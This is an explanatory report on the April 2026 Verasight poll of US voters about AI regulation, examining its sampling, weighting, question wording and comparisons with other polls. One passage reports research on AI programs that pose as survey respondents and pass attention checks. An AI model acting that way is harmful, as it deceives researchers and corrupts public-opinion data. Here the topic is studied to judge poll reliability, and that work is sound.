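# The April 2026 Verasight poll of US voters on AI regulation

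## How the poll was carried out

The American survey firm Verasight polled 2,840 registered US voters for its report *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), published on 20 April. Of those voters, 57% wanted the government to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) significantly, and another 34% wanted some regulation. Just over half (52%) said that the harms of AI outweigh its benefits.

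The two answers on regulation add up to the 91% reported in headlines. The reliability of this figure depends on who answered, when they answered and how Verasight turned their answers into percentages. Verasight explained little of this in the April report, but it describes the methods of its other surveys in more detail, and those descriptions supply most of the missing information.

### The company and its panel

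Verasight is a commercial pollster. Peter Enns, a professor at Cornell University, co-founded it in 2020 while running the Roper Center, a large archive of opinion polls, according to his directory entry on The Org, *Peter Enns*. Its main customers include academics, companies, investors and the news media. Verasight (2026) reports that for the 2025 elections it supplied more than 7,000 interviews with registered voters to The Voter Poll, a joint survey by ABC News, the Associated Press, CBS News, CNN, Fox News and NBC News.

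Verasight names no outside sponsor for the April poll, and it ends the report by inviting researchers to run their own studies on its panel. The poll therefore also serves as advertising, which gives the company a reason to pick lively topics and lead with striking numbers. The company also has a reason to get the numbers right, because it markets itself on accuracy. Its website lists competitors that buy respondents from outside suppliers and contrasts this with its own practice of recruiting every respondent itself.

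The respondents come from an online panel, a pool of people who have agreed to take surveys for small payments. Verasight says in *Better data starts with better recruitment* that the panel has more than 200,000 Americans, recruited in three ways. Some receive a postcard at a randomly drawn address and can reply through a QR code, web link or phone number. Others get a text message sent to a random number. The rest come through targeted online advertising, which the company calls "dynamic online targeting".

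Verasight says its panel mixes people recruited by postcard and text message with people recruited through advertising. The postcards and texts go to people chosen at random, as the mathematics of sampling assumes, while the advertising reaches people who are online and choose to click. Verasight does not report how many April respondents were recruited each way.

### Who counts as a voter

Verasight polled only people it could find in a voter file, whereas most polls on AI survey adults in general. A voter file is a commercial database built from public voter registration records. It shows who is registered to vote and which elections each person voted in, but not who they voted for.

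Roughly, matching means that the pollster gives the vendor what it knows about a panel member, and the vendor looks for that person in its records. When the Pew Research Center (2018) compared five commercial files, it supplied names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses, dates of birth or ages, gender and race. The vendors returned registration, turnout, party affiliation and demographic data for everyone they could find.

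Matching respondents to public voter records means the pollster does not have to rely on their own accounts of how often they vote, which tend to be overstated. Pew Research Center used the same technique in *2016 validated voters* to establish which of its panel members had voted. However, a registered voter who has just moved house or signed up under a nickname may fail to match and so drop out of the sample. Verasight does not give its vendor or match rate in the April report.

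The 2,840 respondents are registered voters, but some of them did not vote in the 2024 general election. Verasight's separate percentages for those who voted and those who didn't imply that roughly a fifth of the sample did not vote, though rounding makes this estimate imprecise. Verasight also identifies primary voters, people whom the file shows voting in a 2024 primary, the election in which parties choose their candidates.

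### When the interviews took place

The April report gives no field dates. The poll was probably part of Verasight's *March 2026 Variety Survey* (2026), for which the company interviewed 3,846 adults from 17 to 19 March. The March questionnaire contains every question in the April report, and the results are nearly identical. The dates used here come from the methods note at the end of the March document, because its header gives an end date of 16 March, a day before the survey began.

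| Answer | April report, 2,840 registered voters | March survey, 3,846 adults |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate AI significantly | 57% | 56% |
| Some regulation | 34% | 34% |
| Minimal regulation | 9% | 10% |
| AI's harms outweigh its benefits | 52% | 52% |
| AI companies primarily responsible for safety | 43% | 43% |
| AI will increase unemployment | 78% | 78% |
| AI will improve my daily life | 51% | 51% |

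The 2,840 voters appear to be the subset of the 3,846 adults whom Verasight could match to a voter file. This is an inference, since Verasight does not state the connection in its report. The shared questionnaire is better evidence for it than the close match between the totals, because two separate polls of this size would often land within a point or two of each other anyway. Some subgroups differ by more than the totals do. Among Republicans, 54% want significant regulation in April and 51% in March. Among adults under 30, the share who hold AI companies primarily responsible for safety is 47% in April and 43% in March. Leaving out people who are not registered could produce gaps of that size.

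If the inference holds, the opinions were already a month old on publication and came from a survey that was mostly about other things. The March questionnaire has 33 questions, and Verasight prints a long block about the war with Iran before the AI items. If respondents saw the questions in that order, they spent several minutes on missiles and petrol prices before anyone asked them about AI. It is unclear whether this affected their answers.

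Verasight describes its screening in the same document. Each panel member must reply to a text message on a mobile phone registered with a major US carrier, and internet phone numbers do not qualify. Software checks for automated respondents. After the interviews, staff confirm that responses come from US internet addresses and remove duplicates and anyone who failed an attention check, gave the same answer to every item in a list, or finished in less than 30% of the median time. Panel members earn points for every survey to which Verasight invites them, whether or not they qualify, which removes the usual incentive to lie about oneself to get into a paid survey. They can exchange the points for cash through PayPal or Venmo, gift cards or donations to charity.

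### Weighting and the margin of error

Some kinds of people answer surveys more readily than others. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, or counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population. *How our surveys work*, from The Argument, a magazine that buys its interviews from Verasight, gives the example of a sample that is 59% female in an electorate that is 54% female. Each woman then counts as 54/59 of a respondent, about 0.92, and each man as 46/41, about 1.12.

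Verasight did not publish a weighting scheme with either the April report or the March survey, but it very probably used its standard one. In a statement on another survey from the same month, Verasight (2026) lists its targets: age, race and ethnicity, sex, income, education, region and metropolitan status from the Census Bureau's Current Population Survey, a Pew benchmark for party allegiance, and the actual 2024 vote. These targets are for all adults. If Verasight weighted a sample to match the adult population and then simply selected the registered voters, those voters may not match the registered population, though the difference is probably small. The Argument takes its targets from a voter file for this reason.

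The margin of error is the range within which chance in sampling alone would move a result, usually at 95% confidence. For a simple random sample the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share giving an answer and n the number of respondents. The factor 1.96 sets the confidence at 95%. Pollsters usually put in p = 0.5, which yields the widest margin. For n = 2,840 that comes to 1.96 × √(0.25 / 2,840), or about ±1.8 percentage points.

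That margin is too small, because weighting makes a sample less precise. If a few respondents count double, the result depends more on who those few are. The design effect is the factor by which weighting increases the variance of an estimate, so the margin grows by its square root. Verasight states a margin of ±2.8 points for its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) of 1,690 adults, allowing for the design effect. The plain formula gives ±2.4. Squaring the ratio of the two margins gives a design effect of about 1.4. With the same design effect, the April poll's margin would be about ±2.2 points.

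Other Verasight surveys suggest a similar margin of error. The March statement has margins of ±3.4 to ±3.6 for groups of 1,000, which implies design effects between 1.2 and 1.35 and an April margin of ±2.0 to ±2.1. However, not every published margin from this panel corrects for weighting. *Strength In Numbers/Verasight Monthly U.S. Politics Poll, February 2026 Wave* (Morris, 2026) gives ±2.5 for 1,566 adults, which is what the plain formula produces without that correction.

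With a margin of error of ±2.2 points, the 57% result is well above half. The 52% who see more harm than benefit may not be a majority, since the range runs from just under 50% to about 54%. The margin for the 91% result is smaller, around ±1.2 points, because results near 0% or 100% vary less. Margins are larger for subgroups: a group of 500 respondents would have a margin of about ±5 points after weighting. Verasight's report does not give the sizes of its subgroups.

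### What the margin leaves out

These calculations account only for random sampling error. They assume that the respondents were real people, were randomly selected, and read the questions.

Everyone on the panel owns a mobile phone and is willing to fill in questionnaires for small sums. Weighting can give the group the right mix of ages, education levels and party loyalties, but it cannot correct for other differences between panel members and people who ignore postcards and never click on advertisements. These differences hardly matter for many topics, but they might bias a poll about a digital technology in either direction. People at ease online may like AI better than others do, or may have seen more of its mistakes. Verasight cites the 2025 elections as proof that its samples are accurate. That is real evidence about votes, but no election has measured how many Americans want AI regulated,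 so there is nothing comparable to check the 57% against.

Careless and dishonest answers can also distort a poll. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes a worldwide trade in filling out surveys for money, in which people abroad buy and sell worker accounts. Verasight's phone and location checks make that difficult, but they don't stop real Americans from clicking without reading. If 5% of respondents had picked at random among the three answers on regulation, the true share for minimal regulation would be about 8% rather than 9%, so random clicking would make the 91% slightly too low. Respondents who always choose the top answer would raise it instead, if "significant regulation" appeared first on their screens as it does in Verasight's tables.

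The newest worry is that some respondents are AI programs. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that answered questionnaires as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Westwood estimated that between 10 and 52 such fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate led in top national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. In Verasight's online survey *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 80% of adults said they were concerned about bots answering surveys.

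Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that a fake respondent in a managed panel must build up a credible history over many surveys and avoid checks on its device and behaviour. They say this is harder than passing a questionnaire and that Westwood never tested it. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected their letter. One of the five researchers works for Prolific, a company that runs such a panel, and another used to advise it. Prolific also paid for a study, covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, that found probable machine text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and in around 16% of those from a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outsiders examine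 its detection tool.

A more independent test that included Verasight came out in October 2026. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first tried their detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, of whom 2.4% failed at least one of the five best tests. The researchers then ran the same survey on seven online platforms. Prolific had the lowest failure rate, at 6.0%, Verasight the second lowest, at 8.6%, and Mechanical Turk the highest, at 41%. Verasight's rate is based on 9 failures among 105 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. A failure also doesn't prove that an AI agent answered the survey, because people who look up answers or paste in text can fail too.

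Judging by Westwood's evidence, Verasight's attention checks would not stop such a program, and the program could easily slow down enough to get past the speed limit. The identity checks are more promising. In its reply to Westwood, *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025), Verasight says a fraudster would need a phone number from a major US carrier, personal details that match public records such as the voter file, a steady location, and consistent answers from one survey to the next. Verasight also limits how many surveys a member may take, which reduces the profit from fraud, but it does not give the limit.

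The voter-file match matters most for the April poll. All 2,840 respondents had to match a real person on the electoral roll, so inventing voters in bulk would be hard. But the match doesn't guarantee that the person answered the survey themselves. A registered voter who had a chatbot fill it in and collected the points would still pass the check.

If 8.6% of the sample were bots and all of them favored significant regulation, the share among human respondents would be about 53% instead of 57%, still a majority. If all the bots also said they saw more harm than good from AI, that share would drop from 52% to 47%, no longer a majority. This is the worst case, since bots would be unlikely to all answer alike.

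## What the 91 percent is made of

The 91% comes from one question about eight industries. In its March survey, Verasight asked, "To what extent should each of the following industries be regulated by the government?" Respondents chose significant, some or minimal regulation for each industry. The 91% combines the 57% who chose significant regulation for AI and the 34% who chose some, leaving out the 9% who chose minimal.

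Verasight gives the shares separately in the April report. In the March document, it combines "significant or some" and lists the total, 90% of all adults, among the main findings. For the April poll, it would be equally correct to add the 34% of voters who answered "some" to the remaining 9% and report that 43% want less than significant regulation.

### A scale without a "no"

The phrase "to what extent" implies that the government should regulate each industry at least a little. Respondents could not answer "none" or "don't know", so a voter who opposed all regulation of AI had to choose "minimal" or perhaps skip the question. Taken literally, the 9% who chose "minimal" also asked for a small amount of regulation.

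*A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* (DeCastellarnau, 2017) reviews the research on answer scales and distinguishes two basic kinds. A unipolar scale measures the amount of something, starting from zero, as in "not important at all" to "important". A bipolar scale runs between opposites, such as "dissatisfied" and "satisfied". Verasight's scale is unipolar but has no answer for zero. It also covers only one side of opinion on regulation, which people can be for or against.

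Other pollsters did let people reject regulation, and their results can be used to estimate how many would have done so here. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports a Fox News poll that asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee AI, and about one in ten said nobody should regulate it. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 78% chose mandatory safety standards for advanced AI and 8% chose no regulation. The shares rejecting regulation in both polls are close to the 9% who chose minimal regulation in Verasight's. Most opponents of regulation were probably already in that 9%, so a "none" option would have split that group and taken little from the 91%.

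A "don't know" option might have mattered more. People pick it more often when they can see it, according to *Political and affective polarisation in a democracy in crisis*, which describes a Spanish panel survey. Some who pick it have no opinion, and others want to save effort. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 14% of voters didn't choose between standards and no regulation. The rest split 91% to 9%, the same as in Verasight's poll.

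The exact match is partly luck, since the AI Policy Institute made the standards easy to favor by describing them as a way to stop AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control. Still, the comparison gives a rough idea of what Verasight's scale leaves out. If 14% of its voters had no real opinion and their answers were spread like everyone else's, the 91% would fall to about 78%, and the 57% to about 49%. A large majority would still favor at least some regulation, but slightly less than half would favor significant regulation.

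Surveys often leave out a "don't know" option. Many of the researchers DeCastellarnau reviews argue that offering one makes data less complete and less valid, though the evidence is mixed. The Spanish survey didn't offer one either, but it let people skip questions. The 91% is best read as a percentage of people who all had to pick a level of regulation, including some who may never have thought about it before.

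Verasight did not define regulation either. The word could cover safety tests before a model's release, privacy rules, or a ban on faked videos of politicians, and the regulation could be federal or state. "Significant" and "some" are also vague. DeCastellarnau gives the example of "often", which to one person means once a week and to another once a day. Similarly, one voter might call a law "some" regulation while another who wants the same law calls it "significant". Verasight's scale lacks fixed endpoints such as "not at all" and "completely", which reduce this problem because everyone understands them the same way.

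The preceding question may also have affected the answers. In the March document, Verasight prints the regulation question right after one asking whether the harms of six technologies, including nuclear weapons, outweigh their benefits. If respondents saw the questions in that order, they had just been thinking about AI's possible harms. Without a comparison group that saw the questions in reverse order, nobody can tell whether this raised the demand for regulation.

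### AI next to seven other industries

Comparing AI with the other industries helps show how much of the 91% is specific to AI. The figures below come from the March sample of all adults.

| Industry | Significant | Some | Minimal | Significant + some |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 60% | 31% | 9% | 91% |
| Artificial intelligence | 56% | 34% | 10% | 90% |
| Airlines | 45% | 44% | 11% | 89% |
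| Stock trading | 42% | 42% | 16% | 84% |
| Online sports betting | 40% | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Casinos | 37% | 44% | 19% | 81% |
| Social media | 27% | 48% | 25% | 75% |
| Restaurants | 17% | 44% | 38% | 61% |

By the same addition, 89% of adults want the government to regulate airlines, almost the same as the 91% for AI, and 61% want it to regulate restaurants. The average for the seven industries other than AI is 80%, so a large total is normal for this question.

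AI's 56% in the "significant" column is 11 points above airlines, 29 above social media and 18 above the average of the other seven industries. Only pharmaceuticals scored higher, and no other industry reached half. Nearly the same share of adults chose minimal regulation for AI and airlines, but among the rest, 62% wanted significant regulation of AI and 51% wanted it for airlines. That proportion is 36% for social media and 28% for restaurants. The 57% in the April report is therefore better evidence of attitudes specific to AI than the 91% is.

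The gaps between industries are also more reliable than the percentages, because the same people rated all eight industries. Someone who distrusts government will tend to give low answers for every industry, and someone who always clicks the top answer will give high ones, but neither habit changes the gaps much. Some of this general attitude toward regulation shows in the results by age. Adults aged 30 to 49 chose minimal regulation more often than any other age group for AI, airlines, casinos, sports betting and social media.

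But the comparison is seriously limited because Verasight asked how much regulation there should be, and people could answer without considering how much already exists. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies the aircraft American airlines fly and licenses their pilots. A drug company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration before it can sell a new medicine. AI had nothing comparable when the poll took place. Congress had passed no nationwide law on it, according to NextShark's *Americans rely on AI but overwhelmingly want government regulation, survey finds*, and *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) describes the American approach as market-led.

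"Some regulation" may therefore mean less regulation than airlines have today, but more than AI has. A person who chose "significant" for pharmaceuticals may be content with the present rules. For AI, the same answer almost certainly means new rules, and even "minimal regulation" could mean more than existing federal law requires. Pharmaceuticals and AI are only 4 points apart in the table, but this doesn't mean the public wants new drug laws about as much as new AI laws.

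Industries rank differently when people are asked whether regulation should change. YouGov's *Industry Regulation* (2026) asked about 45 industries in the same week, and AI came first, with 79% wanting more regulation. Social media was second with 69%, while pharmaceuticals had 65% and airlines 52%. Verasight's question probably makes AI look less unusual than it is compared with industries that already have strict rules.

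### Why social media ranks so much lower

The table shows that far fewer people want significant regulation of social media than of AI, even though social media has gone through years of public debate and hearings in Congress. Verasight's April report takes this as a sign that people see AI as a different and more serious kind of risk. The comparison is fairer than the one with airlines, since neither AI nor social media has its own federal regulator, but it is less clear whether it supports Verasight's conclusion.

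The same survey allows a partial test of Verasight's explanation, because respondents rated the harms and benefits of both technologies just before the regulation question. For AI, 52% said that the harms outweigh the benefits, and 50% said so for social media. More respondents said that the harms *significantly* outweigh the benefits for AI (24%) than for social media (15%). That difference fits Verasight's explanation, but 9 points is small compared with the 29-point gap on regulation.

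People's overall view of a technology is a poor guide to how strictly they want it regulated. Airplanes did best of the six technologies, with 89% saying that the benefits outweigh the harms, but 45% want significant regulation of airlines. Only 27% want significant regulation of social media, which half of adults consider harmful on balance. People may approve of flying because strict rules have made it safe. They may also care more about how bad the worst case is than about the balance of good and bad, and plane crashes and poisonous medicines kill people more directly than social media does. If respondents put AI in the same class as planes and medicines, Verasight is right. But its survey has no question on how severe or how likely people think the harms are, so this is a guess.

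Lundgren and Tallberg provide some support from outside the poll. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States, how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. The scale ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral, so people could reject the idea. The American average was 5.40. Across the countries, people who saw AI as a high risk were more in favor of regulation, while left or right political views made no difference. However, the survey compared people's views on AI and did not ask about social media, so it cannot explain why one technology scores higher than another.

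Free speech is probably a large part of the explanation. For many Americans, regulating social media means letting the government decide what people may post. *Where Americans Stand on Social Media Regulation* (Change Research, 2026) reports that 32% of 1,991 adults polled in late 2025 supported a government role in overseeing or regulating the major platforms, and 56% opposed it. Change Research links the opposition to disputes over which posts platforms remove or promote. Pew Research Center (2025) also found that support for government restrictions on violent content online had fallen since 2023, and that more people put freedom of information first.

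The 32% is also a reason for caution about Verasight's scale, on which 75% of adults wanted significant or some regulation of the same industry. The lack of a "no" option cannot explain the whole difference, because YouGov offered "less regulation" and "no change" and still found 69% in favor of more. The phrase "having a role in overseeing" may have made people think of censorship more readily than the word "regulated" did in a list of industries. Whatever the cause, a total from Verasight's three answers can be more than twice the support found in a poll that lets people say no. The other polls suggest a much smaller difference for AI, but the 91% alone could not show that.

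Americans also worry about censorship in AI law when a pollster raises it. In a January 2026 survey by the free-speech group FIRE (2026), 72% worried that politicians could use limits on AI-made content to silence their critics, and 41% were very or extremely concerned. Verasight did not raise censorship with its respondents, who may have been thinking of jobs or safety when they rated AI and of their own posts when they rated social media. If so, the gap comes partly from respondents understanding "regulation" differently in the two cases.

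People may also be protecting something they use every day. Adults under 35 are the heaviest users, and Change Research found the most opposition among them, at 63%, compared with 46% among those aged 65 and over. Views on regulating AI differ less by age. According to Balara, voters under 30 are three times as likely as those over 65 to use AI monthly, but in Verasight's survey 56% of adults under 30 want it significantly regulated, almost the same as the 60% among the oldest group. Perhaps young people do not expect rules for AI companies to restrict their own use.

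Finally, AI may rank higher than social media in Verasight's table because it is newer. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), 26% of adults said that AI had affected their own lives negatively, slightly fewer than the 30% who said so of social media, while 9% were unsure about AI and 3% about social media. So worse personal experience does not explain AI's higher place. People may want strict rules because they expect harms, which would fit Verasight's reading, or because they don't yet know what to expect and prefer to be careful. Verasight's question cannot separate these two reasons, but demand that comes from caution about something new may fade as people get used to it.

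## Whether voters think AI does more harm than good

Voters were much more divided on whether AI does more harm than good than they were on regulation. In Verasight's April report, 52% said that the harms of AI outweigh its benefits (23% significantly and 29% somewhat), and 48% said that the benefits outweigh the harms (10% significantly and 38% somewhat).

The 4-point lead for harm is just within the margin of error, so voters may be evenly split. The estimated margin is ±2.2 points on each share and about ±4.4 on the gap between them, because each point added to one share comes off the other. Strong opinions lean more clearly toward harm. 23% of voters felt strongly that AI does more harm and 10% felt strongly that it does more good, with a margin of only about ±2.4 on that 13-point gap. But two-thirds of voters chose one of the two "somewhat" answers.

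Men are more likely than women to see more benefit than harm in AI (54% against 44%), and college graduates are more likely to than people with a high school education or less (54% against 43%). The gap between Republicans and Democrats is about as large (53% against 43%), which is small for American politics. In the March survey, 71% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats agreed that the war with Iran was necessary.

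### AI next to five other technologies

The March survey covered six technologies. These are the answers of all 3,846 adults, with Verasight's two harm categories combined in the last column.

| Technology | Benefits significantly outweigh harms | Benefits somewhat | Harms somewhat | Harms significantly | Harms, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplanes | 52% | 37% | 8% | 3% | 11% |
| Cars | 49% | 39% | 8% | 3% | 11% |
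| The internet | 34% | 45% | 16% | 5% | 21% |
| Social media | 9% | 40% | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| Artificial intelligence | 10% | 38% | 28% | 24% | 52% |
| Nuclear weapons | 7% | 16% | 23% | 54% | 77% |

Ratings varied widely across the six technologies, which suggests that voters answered with some care, since careless clicking would have made the results more alike. Voters viewed AI much less favorably than the internet, and only nuclear weapons had a larger share of voters choosing the strongest category of harm.

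The results by age, like those for social media and airlines, suggest that people do not want rules simply in proportion to the harm they see. Adults under 30 are the most negative about AI, with 59% saying that its harms outweigh its benefits, compared with 47% of those aged 65 and over. Yet adults under 30 are slightly less likely to want significant regulation.

Many voters evidently think AI does more good than harm and also want it regulated, which are compatible views. Since 48% see more benefit than harm and 91% want significant or some regulation, at least 39% must hold both views.

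Perceived harm probably still matters to whether voters support regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found that individuals' perceived risk was linked to their support for regulation, and averages for age groups can hide such a link. Democrats are also more likely than Republicans both to see net harm and to want significant regulation. But the 52% and the 57% measure different things, so the first doesn't show that voters are evenly split on rules, and the second doesn't show that most of them think AI is bad.

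### Jobs and daily life

Voters agree much more about jobs. In the April report, 78% agreed that AI will increase unemployment, 35% strongly and 43% somewhat. This figure could be too high because Verasight asked voters to agree or disagree with a statement, and people tend to agree with such statements.

Other polls suggest that this result is roughly accurate. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone in the same week as Verasight's March survey. Given three options for AI's effect on job opportunities, 70% chose fewer, 7% chose more, and 18% chose little difference. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% said AI would reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years.

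People can expect AI to cause job losses without expecting to lose their own jobs. In the Quinnipiac poll, only 30% of employed people were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 26% of Verasight's voters expect higher unemployment but still think the benefits of AI outweigh the harms.

On Verasight's other question about the future, 51% of voters agreed that AI will improve their daily life (10% strongly) and 49% disagreed (23% strongly). Verasight writes that those who disagreed "think AI will make daily life worse", but a person who expects no change would also have to disagree.

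In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters from the week of the April report, 43% said AI makes no difference to their personal life, 30% said it hurts, and 26% said it helps (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). Those answers are in the present tense, so some of the 43% may expect AI to affect them later. Even so, Verasight's 49% and 51% probably both include many people who expect AI not to affect them.

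People also tend to think AI is worse for society than for themselves. In a poll published in October and covered in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57% called AI bad for society and 49% called it bad for them personally. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern from Pew in February, with 40% of adults expecting a negative impact on society over the next 20 years and 31% expecting one on themselves. Verasight did not specify whose harms and benefits its question meant. If some respondents thought of the country and others of their own lives, the result would fall between the two measures, as 52% falls between the ABC poll's two figures.

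### What happens when people can choose the middle

None of the four answers in Verasight's March survey let voters say that AI's harms and benefits are about equal. Two months later, the company asked a similar question with a middle answer. In Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026), 35% of 1,000 adults agreed with the statement "On balance, the benefits of AI outweigh the risks," 37% disagreed and 27% neither agreed nor disagreed. Unlike the March survey, this one found no majority on the side of harm.

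The middle answer is the obvious explanation, but the two surveys differ in other ways. The May statement is about risks, which may never happen, while the March question is about harms. Someone who thinks the risks and benefits are equal could also disagree with the May statement. In March, respondents rated AI in a list with airplanes and nuclear weapons. The April figures are for registered voters and the May figures are for all adults, though this hardly matters, since the adults in the March survey also split 52% to 48%. The comparison therefore suggests that the format affected the answers, but it can't show by how much.

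Measuring how the answer options affect a poll's results takes an experiment. In the 1970s the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser gave random halves of national samples different versions of the same question, and collected the results in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). When they offered a middle answer, the share choosing it was typically 10 to 20 percentage points higher than when people had to volunteer it. An explicit "don't know" option typically drew about a fifth of the sample. People with weak feelings were the most likely to move to the middle, but the balance among those who still took a side usually changed little.

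Excluding the 27% in the middle, respondents to Verasight's May survey split 51% to 49% against AI, nearly the same as in its March survey. The forced choice made people look more opinionated than they are, but it did not obviously push them toward saying AI does more harm than good.

NBC News (2026) provides a better comparison, because the same 1,000 registered voters answered both kinds of question in one interview, between 27 February and 3 March. When asked whether the risks or benefits of AI were greater, 57% chose the risks and 34% the benefits, while 2% volunteered "a little of both" and 7% were not sure. Earlier in the interview, they had rated their feelings about AI on a scale with a neutral point, and 46% were negative, 27% neutral and 26% positive. The negative majority again disappears when voters can choose a neutral answer, but the balance among those who took a side hardly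 changes, with 63% negative on the risks-or-benefits question and 64% on the scale. However, feelings about AI are not quite the same as a judgment of its risks.

Results differ in larger surveys that offer a middle answer. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a panel of about 1,300 adults what impact AI would have on the United States over ten years (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In June and July, 39% expected a negative impact, 18% a positive one and 35% an equal mixture. In the Gallup survey, 52% said that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. The table compares these polls, and its last column gives the share of negative answers among people who took a side.

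| Poll | Middle answer offered | Negative | Middle or no opinion | Positive | Negative among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, April report | No | 52% | 0% | 48% | 52% |
| Balara, April (unfavorable or favorable) | No | 54% | 3% | 43% | 56% |
| ABC News, October (society) | No | 57% | 1% | 42% | 58% |
| Quinnipiac University, March (daily life) | No | 55% | 11% | 34% | 62% |
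| NBC News, March (risks or benefits) | No | 57% | 9% | 34% | 63% |
| Verasight, May | Yes | 37% | 27% | 35% | 51% |
| NBC News, March (feelings) | Yes | 46% | 28% | 26% | 64% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Yes | 39% | 43% | 18% | 68% |
| Gallup, 2026 | Yes | 39% | 52% | 9% | 81% |

A majority was negative about AI in every poll without a middle answer and in none of the polls with one. A headline that most Americans think AI is harmful therefore depends partly on whether the pollster offered a middle answer. But the positive share varies far more than the negative share, from 48% in Verasight's poll down to 9% in Gallup's. Many people who say the benefits somewhat outweigh the harms when they have to choose a side apparently prefer to say the two are equal when they can. "Equal amounts of harm and good" is also a real opinion, which makes it more attractive than "neither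 agree nor disagree". So Verasight's decision not to offer a middle answer probably inflated the 48% more than the 52%.

Verasight's result is also the least negative about AI of the five forced-choice results. People without an opinion cannot explain all of the difference. If everyone in the NBC poll who was unsure or said "both" had chosen the benefits, that side would have reached 43%, still 5 points below Verasight's figure. The word "risks" may account for some of the remaining difference. Verasight's wording may also have contributed, because the question asked whether the benefits outweigh the harms and mentioned the opposite view only in the answer options. Members of an online panel may also be more comfortable with technology than people who answer the phone.

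The wording of a question can even produce a positive result. When Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, asked 6,594 people online in March whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about the future development of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. People can be optimistic about AI's future and still think it does harm now.

The polls are more consistent on strong views, which are more often negative than positive. In the NBC poll, 22% felt very negative about AI and 5% very positive. In the ABC poll, 17% called it extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good. Annenberg found that 21% expected a very negative impact on the country and 8% a very positive one. Verasight's 23% against 10% fits this pattern and, unlike the 52%, does not depend on how the question treats people in the middle.

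### How opinion has moved since 2025

Attitudes to AI became more negative between 2025 and 2026. The best evidence comes from pollsters who repeated their own questions, because the wording stayed the same. In the Quinnipiac polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share expecting more good fell only from 38% to 34%, while the share without an opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Much of the increase may therefore have come from people forming an opinion rather than changing one, although Quinnipiac interviewed different people each time and so could not track individual changes. The share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose more, from 56% in 2025 to 70% in 2026.

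*State of the Facts 2026*, a survey by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, shows a similar change in views of AI's effect on society as a whole. The share who said AI would do more to hurt than to help rose from 44% in 2025 to 52% in the summer of 2026, and the share who said it would do more to help fell from 22% to 14%.

Longer-running polls suggest that 2025 was an unusually good year for AI's reputation. In Gallup's surveys, the share who saw more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Napolitan News Service (2025) found the same pattern among registered voters. In June 2023, 35% called AI programs good for America and 34% called them bad. By July 2025, 48% called them good and 28% bad, but by December the split was 41% to 40%. Adults under 30, however, have become more negative since 2023. In Gallup's surveys, the share of them who saw more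 harm than good rose from 30% that year to 47% in 2026.

Comparing polls that ask different questions can suggest a false trend. In a Fox News poll from November 2025, covered by Balara (2025) in *How do voters feel about AI?*, 50% of voters called AI a good thing in day-to-day life. In the Verasight poll five months later, 26% said it helps their personal life, but 43% chose "no difference", and it is impossible to tell how much of the drop would remain without that option.

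Most of the shift probably came before Verasight's interviews in March. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of the same people in February and March and again in June and July, and found no significant change in the impact they expected AI to have. Across the full samples, the share expecting a negative impact went from 42% to 39%, well within the margin of error. Opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 49% to 61% over the same months, so the survey could detect changes in opinion. Views on the speed of AI also look stable. About two-thirds of adults told Pew in February that AI was advancing too fast, and Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports 64% in an AP-NORC poll published in October.

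In the Quinnipiac polls, expectations of harm rose by 11 points in a year, while the share of people who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. Yet people who use AI are less negative about it than those who don't. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month. Using AI may make people more positive about it, or people who already like it may use it more. If familiarity does reassure people, the effect has so far been too weak to stop the public from becoming more worried overall.

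## Two readings of the result

Worry about AI is growing, but Verasight's figures on regulation can be read in two ways. Advocates of regulation think such results show that voters want strong rules and that politicians have been slow to notice. Others reply that voters give up nothing by saying yes to a pollster, and might want much less regulation if they had to sacrifice something for it.

### The case that voters demand strong rules

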